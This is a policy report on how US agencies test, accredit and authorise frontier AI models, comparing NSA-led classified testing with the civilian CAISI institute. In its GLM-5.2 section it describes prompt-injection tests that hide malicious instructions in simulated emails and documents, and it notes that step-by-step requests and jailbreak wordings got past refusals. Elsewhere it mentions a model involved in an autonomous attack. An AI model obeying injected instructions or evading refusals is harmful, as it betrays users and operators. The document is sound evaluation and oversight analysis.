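# Trusted evaluation as a basis for security and safety standards for AI used inside government

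## Evaluation, accreditation and authorisation: the basics

Government departments now use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, in ordinary offices and on classified networks. Some let the models work as agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving each step. Most departments did not build these models and cannot examine them in depth, so they rely on evaluations done by others. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves, or how well it resists attack. People disagree about whether such evaluations can support binding security and safety rules, and the question is increasingly practical in the United States.

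An AI model goes through several steps before a civil servant uses it. An evaluator tests it. A standard specifies the results or practices required. An assessor checks the product against the standard, a step called conformity assessment, and may issue a certificate. An accreditation body confirms that the evaluator or assessor is competent. Finally, an official inside the agency accepts the remaining risk and allows the system to run, a decision the US government calls an authorisation to operate. If the evaluator measured the wrong thing, the official can still approve a system that nobody has really checked, even when every later party does its job properly.

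### What agencies use the models for

The largest example is GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal to commercial AI, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff use it mostly for paperwork, such as planning, policy, logistics, administration and travel forms. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who counted 1.7 million users among roughly 3 million personnel, with about half a million using it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same days in September, but on either count more than half the department has tried it. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department used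 generative AI. By spring 2026, staff had built some 100,000 agents.

The official whom Harper quotes said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks as well as its unclassified ones, and into special access programmes, which have further restrictions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, tells the national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay".

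Civilian use is more scattered. A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 AI systems, from clinical tools to benefits processing (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems*). That count covers all kinds of AI, so it does not show how many of the systems use a frontier model. Use was growing fast even before the latest models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that reported AI uses at the 11 agencies it reviewed rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative AI use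 rose ninefold.

### Why agencies rely on outside testing

A vendor knows its own model better than anyone, but it also gains the most from a good score. Even a vendor that reports its results honestly can choose which risks to examine. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, argues in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside evaluators can check a company's claims without the company's conflict of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test.

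Agencies have limited control over what AI they receive through purchasing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that vendors sometimes introduced AI that no one had specified. One agency bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot. The agency had no written requirement to test the chatbot against. GAO warns that leaving AI terms out of a contract raises the risk of cost growth and of "model drift", a loss of reliability over time.

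Testing everything in-house is also unrealistic. Some officials told GAO that they struggled to get data scientists even to read contractors' proposals. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop for AI tasks "untenable" because the department lacks the staff and contract support after the cuts. A customs official at the same event wanted people kept in the loop but, in Will's account, did not explain where the staff would come from.

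Before February 2025, UK AISI wrote that its lightest tier of testing, which is automated and which it admitted gives low confidence, took one to two weeks from start to report. At one week per system, a single team would need roughly seven years to test all 367 systems at Veterans Affairs once. Many of those systems are surely simpler than a frontier model and would take less time. But vendors keep updating their products, so the team would have to start again long before it finished.

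Agencies could at least share what they learn from buying AI. In April 2026 GAO found that the four agencies it studied did not systematically collect lessons from these purchases, including lessons about testing requirements, so they had little to share.

### An older chain: cryptographic modules

Governments have long bought products that they cannot judge by looking. One example is the cryptographic module, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. A bad module can seem the same as a good one to its user. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, built a full chain of trust around these modules.

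NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* sets out who does what under FIPS 140-3, a federal standard that takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The requirements cover 11 areas at four increasing levels of security, because a module in a guarded building faces different threats from one in an unprotected place. A companion document, ISO/IEC 24759, specifies how laboratories must test each requirement and what evidence the vendor must supply, so that laboratories test consistently.

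A vendor takes its cryptographic module to an independent laboratory. NIST's accreditation programme, NVLAP, has already examined that laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and reporting. The laboratory tests the module and sends the results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Reviewers there discuss their comments with the laboratory and, once satisfied, validate the module and add it to a public database.

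Under the rules in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a federal agency that needs encryption must use a validated module, and data encrypted with an unvalidated one counts as unencrypted. If the programme revokes a validation, agencies must stop using the module. More than 1,000 modules hold an active validation, which normally lasts five years. Validation covers only the module, so an agency official must still decide whether to grant the larger system an authorisation to operate.

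Some of this arrangement would carry over to AI, but two things make it difficult to copy. The first is that AI changes faster than the standards process. FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and agencies could go on putting modules validated under the previous standard into new systems until September 2026. GenAI.mil did not exist for the first six of those seven years. The second difficulty, probably the harder one, is that most requests to a language model have no single correct answer, whereas an encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key and input, so a laboratory can say definitively that a module got it wrong. In its early lessons, UK AISI judged the science "too nascent" for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

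### Model, system and organisation

When people say "the AI passed its tests", they could mean tests of at least three different things. A good result for one does not transfer to the others.

The model is the trained network, which an evaluator can question in isolation. The system is what an agency runs, and consists of the model, its instructions and filters, the files it can read, the tools it can operate and the network it sits on. The organisation is the developer. An assessor examines its practices, such as how it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who can change them, and what happens after an incident.

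The Defense Department's portal shows how easily evaluation, accreditation and authorisation are confused. According to Vincent, the department's press releases indicate that ChatGPT and Grok have cleared Impact Level 5, which covers cloud environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. This clearance is a real safeguard, but a model can still invent a regulation inside a secure data centre. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before its approval, which also leaves open how often its answers are right.

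A system can also change while its model stays the same. UK AISI says that new tools such as web search, further training for a special domain, or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) could justify fresh testing. On that reasoning, an evaluation of the underlying model provides only limited information about the department's 100,000 agents, because each may combine different instructions, files and permissions.

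A government can judge an organisation without assessing its model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered Claude off national security systems. Its decision did not rest on a test score. A federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026, as Vincent reported. In September, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

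### Security and safety

Security is resistance to attack, theft and tampering. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, steal the model's weights, or poison its training data. Safety concerns harmful behaviour or errors that occur without an attacker. For example, a chatbot might misstate a benefits rule, or an agent might delete the wrong records because it misunderstood the request.

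Some precautions improve both security and safety. Rojas, the Agriculture Department official, would let agents run on their own only with "minimal privileges" and continuous monitoring. An agent with few permissions does less damage, whether someone hijacks it or it makes a mistake. Tests overlap less, because an evaluator who measures how often hidden instructions succeed learns nothing about ordinary mistakes.

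A single event can raise both security and safety questions. In August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through a service authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that clears cloud products. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. Such an attack is a security problem for its target. For an agency considering the model, it raises a safety question if the model acted without being told to, and a question about misuse if a person directed it.

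Much of the testing that government evaluators do today is for misuse. They test whether a model could help someone break into computers or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop that person. The results matter for national security but are much less useful to a benefits office, because a model that can't help anyone make a weapon can still get the pension rules wrong.

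### The main bodies, and a change of name

NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated on 30 September 2026, describes the agency's AI work as research, testing, guidelines and standards. The page's title reflects an order that President Trump signed on 29 September, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Agencies must now replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in their official communications and other non-statutory documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and that the order doesn't change statutes, existing regulations or contracts. Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but "SI" in a federal procurement document is not a claim about how capable the product is. Giella (2026), in *Trump's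 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December.

The testing centre inside NIST was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and since about September 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also works on security guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. So far, CAISSI has no power comparable to NIST's power to bar an agency from using a revoked cryptographic module.

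The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In June 2026, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave it a part in AI testing. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models. The order's term for a model whose cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold is "covered frontier model". The order's text in the Federal Register also provides for agencies to get access to these models, where appropriate, for their own cyber defence.

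The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. It also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try chat, coding and summarising tools from different models and measure their performance before buying. The Office of Management and Budget is the White House office that sets rules for agencies. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), it expects an official to authorise an AI system before deployment but only encourages testing before the contract.

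People who accept all of this still disagree about who should test AI systems and whether tests can support a standard. Some want the national security agencies to do the testing, because they hold the secret intelligence about threats and run the most sensitive networks. Supporters of a civilian institute such as CAISSI prefer a public body that developers will cooperate with and that can publish its findings. Others would give the work to independent private evaluators, because government cannot hire enough specialists or move fast enough, and would use accreditation to maintain the quality of the evaluators' work. A fourth group doubts that a test score can be the basis for a standard at all, and would rather depend on access controls, monitoring and contract terms that remain in force however the model behaves.

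## The case for testing by national security agencies

The argument for having national security agencies test AI models is that realistic tests can require classified information. To test whether a model could help a hostile state break into a US military network, an evaluator has to know how that state's hackers operate, which weaknesses they look for and what protects the network. The government classifies most of this information, so only people with security clearances may read it, and they may work with it only on classified systems. An outside evaluator can still test the model on public hacking exercises, but has to guess how the scores relate to the attack that officials fear.

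The NSA already does some of this work. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the agency is trying out Mythos, a model whose first version Anthropic withheld from the public because of its skill at finding unknown software flaws. NSA staff use it to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, two tasks that a university could hardly do.

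Publishing such tests would also carry risks. A good test of hacking skill contains real techniques, so publishing it would show adversaries what American analysts know, and they could learn from the results which model is most worth stealing. Developers could train on published questions until the scores meant little. If the threshold were published, a company could keep its model just below it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists much that the White House has withheld, but acknowledges that the secrecy may be partly unavoidable.

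Some defenders of civilian testing accept much of this. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican, asks the White House to let NIST's testing centre keep testing and, where possible, publishing. He also calls the NSA's expertise and resources "critical" and warns that foreign states could steal American models, poison data or plant malicious prompts.

The case for testing by national security agencies is strong for hacking and much weaker elsewhere. Most GenAI.mil users do paperwork, and checking whether a chatbot gets the travel rules right doesn't require secret intelligence. Even for hacking, the case supports only running some tests on classified systems with cleared staff. That doesn't mean the NSA has to run them, since civilian officials and contractors can hold clearances too.

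### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the testing. These three led the work but had to consult several other offices, including the government's civilian testers at NIST.

The agencies' first task was to build the classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

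The NSA Director makes the final decision, but the order is less clear than most accounts suggest about what the Director decides. Right after the passage on setting the threshold, the order assigns "such a determination" to the Director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, this means the Director sets the threshold. Defense One takes it to mean the Director decides which systems cross it. In practice, the same official will probably do both.

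The steps after that require the developer's consent. A company can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The company and the government choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure. The partners may receive the model well before its public release. A leaked earlier draft allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to a commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

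Finally, the order states that section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release an AI model.

This makes the designation an odd basis for a standard. A cryptographic module passes or fails, and an agency may use one that passes, but designation as a covered frontier model shows only that a model is good at hacking. The order treats that ability partly as a reason to make the model more widely available. Another section directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get covered models for their own defence, where appropriate. A civil servant can learn from the NSA's designation that a model is powerful, but not whether it will leak her files or misread a regulation.

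Critics doubt that the scheme is as voluntary as it looks. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner cites the events that followed. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it gave the government their names. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

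Export controls rest on different legal powers from this order, and Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration has since lifted the restrictions. The voluntary framework also did not exist yet when OpenAI held back its model. But any developer deciding whether to take part will remember both episodes, and taking part is not really voluntary if the developer expects to be punished for refusing.

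### The August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies at a staff-level meeting and had no plans to let anyone else read it, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

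Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release.

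Excluding open-weight models adds a condition that the order doesn't contain. A model's skill at hacking is the same whether or not its weights are public. Officials seem to have had doubts about the exclusion themselves. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that they told companies at the same meeting that they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

Much of the rest may be familiar to the large developers, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The administration has not named the models likely to qualify or announced when testing will begin. It was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models". He named no companies and did not say whether any developer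 had yet handed over an unreleased model.

The case for secrecy applies to only part of the testing arrangement. The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also secret, but the order doesn't classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. That is true, but a foreign hacker would learn very little from the rules for choosing a trusted partner or protecting a company's trade secrets. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that outsiders will learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any result.

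The secrecy also has commercial drawbacks. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its next model around them, while a smaller one has to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. The commentator on LessWrong pointed out that even in the large companies, most staff have no security clearance. The engineers who built a model may therefore not be able to learn how the government measured it, which makes any fault harder to fix.

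### NSPM-11 and its missing test methods

The order covers models before their release. Three days later the president signed the national security memorandum NSPM-11, which covers the AI that military and intelligence agencies adopt and comes much closer to a standard. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the White House text defines each term.

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended use. Steerability means people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability means they can monitor what it does and correct it.

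These definitions are sensible, but nobody could test a system against them as they stand. Someone has to decide what "as required" means for each tool, including how often it may fail, because a tool that summarises intercepted messages fails differently from one that plans fuel deliveries. Steerability is even harder to test, because it concerns internal behaviour and most testers see only outputs. A model can give the right answers in a test without pursuing the objectives its operators intended. Controllability depends heavily on the system around the model, since an operator needs good logs and a working off switch with any model.

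Two further documents were supposed to supply the detail within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Section 5(e) required the Director of National Intelligence, the defense secretary and the NSA Director to develop a joint strategy on AI risk, with guidance setting baseline security practices for all the national security agencies. Section 5(f) required the same three officials to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the government's umbrella term for checking that a system works as required. The methods had to include ways to verify that high-security AI systems meet their requirements and to keep those systems up to standard in service.

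The agencies do not appear to have published either document, and whether they delivered them is not publicly known. Both go to White House officials for review first. The test methods can be classified, and the agencies need to publish them only "where appropriate". So the work could be late, or a finished standard could be on a classified network. The nearest public product is guidance that the NSA (2026) issued in October with CAISSI and others. It explains how organisations can prepare for and manage AI incidents, but it doesn't give an agency a way to test a model.

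Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026) pairs two commentaries on the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, gives the better argument for bringing the testing in-house. The government depends on AI it did not design and cannot replicate, he writes, so it has to build its own means of trusting it: standard test methods, a dedicated test range, and the people and computing power to run them. This argument rests less on secrecy than on the government's inability to make the AI itself or easily stop using it.

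That is a good reason for government to test, and it explains why NSPM-11 called for plans for an AI test range. But Nguyen also writes that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". The four properties will remain aspirations until methods to verify them exist and the agencies use them.

### What the previous memorandum gave to civilians

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, which the Biden White House issued in October 2024. NSM-25 made NIST's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, the main point of contact for private AI developers. It also put the institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified safety testing before release, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The physics organisation AIP reported that the institute's remit included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, while the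 Energy Department handled nuclear risks. Within 180 days, the institute had to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, the trade outlet FedScoop reported.

NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable. Its section on security practices directs the security agencies to coordinate with the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury, but omits the Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST. The president also did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary.

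In 2024 President Biden told a civilian institute to lead testing and to work in the open where it could, but in 2026 President Trump gave the corresponding jobs to officials who can classify the method, the threshold and the result. The two policies still overlap. Civilian testing under NSM-25 was voluntary too, and that memorandum also had a classified annex. CAISI still runs unclassified evaluations, and the executive order gives NIST a consulting role. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and the other of the two commentators, finds more continuity than change in the policy as a whole. He worries more about whether anyone will trust this White House to carry it out.

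### One official, two jobs

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. No outsider with the technical knowledge to catch an error takes part. If the benchmark measures the wrong skills, the office that chose them may never find out, because it also judges the results.

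In the older arrangement for cryptographic modules, NIST also has a role in both the standard and the validation, but the requirements are public and an independent laboratory does the testing. Liu would give the missing role of independent tester to federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, and leave the final decision to cleared officials.

A defender of the order can reply that a designation has too little effect to need such a check. Under the order, a developer whose model the NSA wrongly designates loses at most 30 days, and only if it chose to take part. The Director shares the work on the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and must consult other officials before deciding. Another assessor would also take up part of a short window. Liu concedes the extra time and expense but considers them manageable.

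The reply works for false alarms but not for misses. If a dangerous model scores below a badly chosen threshold, it never enters the scheme, and the officials whom the Director consults may have only the NSA's own numbers to judge by. The reply also weakens as more depends on the designation. A mistake that delays a company by 30 days is tolerable, but one that leads to export controls, or that a procurement office treats as a safety approval, is much more serious.

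The Director's other posts increase the concentration. General Joshua Rudd, now the Director, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in written answers (2026) that he would also lead US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and serve as National Manager for the government's national security systems. The same person therefore has a role in the test methods, oversees the security of the networks where the models will run, and commands people who may want to use them. Supporters can argue that nobody else sees both the attack and the defence. That is a reasonable argument for the Director's expertise, but it doesn't answer Liu's complaint that nobody can check that expertise.

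### Coverage and money

On 9 July, before the framework existed, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

The first of these looks unlikely for now, at least among the largest American companies, because three of them helped with the draft and sell to the government that runs the scheme. The order allows at most 30 days for testing, which is longer than the one or two weeks that UK AISI once needed for its lightest automated tests, but probably not long enough for a thorough study of a model with new abilities.

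The worry about narrow criteria came true within a month, when the framework left out open models. The omission is easier to defend for Chinese open models than for American ones. The NSA can download and test any open model without permission once it is released, and Chinese developers would not have joined a voluntary pre-release scheme anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. But a developer cannot take back weights once it publishes them, so a warning about an American model would be most useful in the weeks before release. The gap also matters inside government, because NSPM-11 encourages the security agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products. The agencies would have to rely entirely on the unpublished TEVV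 methods to evaluate those open models.

The Congressional Research Service also sees a security risk in the scheme itself. Federal systems would hold sensitive details of several companies' models alongside data on cyber threats, which would make them an attractive target. The NSA has experience guarding secrets, and the order requires safeguards against theft and insider threats. But sharing an unreleased model still adds another place from which someone could steal it.

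The order relies on existing budgets, and the only cost it assigns to a particular department is for its own publication, which the Pentagon pays. It calls for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for the 2027 fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmark would need and which organisations should do the technical work.

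Supporters can answer that the extra cost should be modest because the NSA already has the cleared staff and secure computers that a new body would have to acquire. That may be right for building the benchmark, but keeping it current is harder because models improve quickly, and a test that distinguishes between them one year may not do so the next. The specialists who can update the benchmark are also the ones the NSA needs for its own operations. Nguyen, who supports the in-house approach, does not assume that existing budgets will be enough and wants Congress to fund talent, computing power and independent evaluation in its next defence and intelligence legislation.

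## The case for a civilian testing institute

Supporters of a civilian institute argue that a public body with no product or intelligence operations of its own has less reason to favor a particular result. A developer wants to sell its model. An intelligence agency may want to use the same model against foreign networks, and it has good reasons to keep quiet about any weakness it finds. A civilian institute can give every developer's model the same tests and publish the methods, so that a university or an agency's own engineers can repeat the work and catch mistakes.

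A civilian testing institute can also do dull but necessary research that nobody else has much reason to pay for. Small choices in how to run a test can change the score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower unless testers used a prompt supplied by its developer. Somebody has to notice such effects and settle on a fair procedure, but a company that did this work in public would help its competitors. NIST has done similar work for other technologies since 1901.

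Publishing findings lets more people benefit from them. The Office of Sen. Budd (2026) points out that the leading AI companies already work with outside researchers and benchmarking groups, and argues that open findings help researchers who do later studies.

### Agreements and access

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It continued to test models, although observers had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI development.

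CAISI gets access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, bringing the number of companies to five.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let the centre test models before public release, and often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers from other parts of government can take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Any changes developers make as a result are voluntary. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

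Testers want versions of a model with fewer safeguards because they learn little from a refusal. A model that declines to write an attack program may lack the skill, or its developer may have trained it to refuse, and an outsider with an ordinary account can't easily tell which. If the model does have the skill, someone who steals the weights or finds the right wording could bypass the refusal.

The civilian centre can already work on classified systems and bring in officials who know the threats, which weakens part of the argument for giving the hacking tests to the NSA. The centre still depends on those officials for intelligence.

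Britain set up its own institute in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It also relies on developers' consent for early access. UK AISI maintains Inspect, free software for running AI tests, which CAISI used for the agent tests in its main assessments of 2026. This is a practical benefit of open methods, since one government could use a tool another had paid for without negotiating for it.

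Industry has mostly welcomed the American agreements. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, calls CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work in government. But he is praising a body that brings companies together "on a voluntary basis", and he might not support one that could stop a release.

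### The assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's 21-page assessment, which NIST (2026) released on 17 July, covers what the model can do, how well it resists hijacking, and what it refuses to help with.

The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. They warn that results from Z.ai's service might differ, especially for security and safeguards. To check their set-up, they reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two public benchmarks.

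For the capability tests, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and with three American closed ones: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It ran the American models without the filters that normally surround them, though it left in place the refusals that training had built into the models themselves. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

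| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
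| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 scores about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench, but an agency that looked only at science and mathematics would conclude that it could pick any of the five models. The results probably differ partly because PortBench is CAISI's own test and its questions are not public, so no developer can have trained on them, and partly because the mathematics test has become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

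Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The hijacking tests are closer to what an agency worries about. CAISI ran each model as an assistant in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model and situation, it used separate practice cases to choose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. It then measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. No public attack succeeded against GLM-5.2.

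CAISI then used an automated system to devise attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test covered only one attacker goal and one attack route, with five runs, so it is weaker evidence than the first. However, a serious attacker would behave more like the automated system than like someone copying old attacks from the internet.

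The results on misuse depended heavily on how the testers asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added publicly known wordings meant to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step with no stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Because users of an open model can train the refusals away, CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on what a determined person could get from the model.

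Suppose an agency is considering running GLM-5.2 on its own servers as an assistant that reads staff email. CAISI tested the model in nearly that configuration, so the agency can reasonably expect it to resist common attacks. The agency should also assume that a patient attacker will get through, and so restrict who can use the model or add filters. The assessment does not cover mistakes in ordinary office work, and CAISI reported no search for any harmful behaviour planted during training. Z.ai had reported no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, so without CAISI the agency would have had no official figures on the risks it most needed to know about.

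### Tests that the developer did not choose

DeepSeek V4 Pro was a milder case of the same problem. DeepSeek did report results, and on the benchmarks it selected, the model appeared about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its own nine benchmarks in advance and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks could explain the difference even if its figures were accurate.

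CAISI combines nine scores into one using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

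DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies its odds of solving a task by about 14. So on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

A single number is convenient for a purchasing office, but it can hide differences the office needs to know about. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics, 97% to 92%, and lost to it on hacking puzzles, 32% to 46%. The formula gives each model only one ability value, so it cannot represent such differences. An agency should check the results for tasks that resemble its own work, if there are any.

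CAISI's assessment also found that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest comparable American model, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and could have left out this result in DeepSeek's favour, so its publication is some evidence that CAISI assessed the model fairly.

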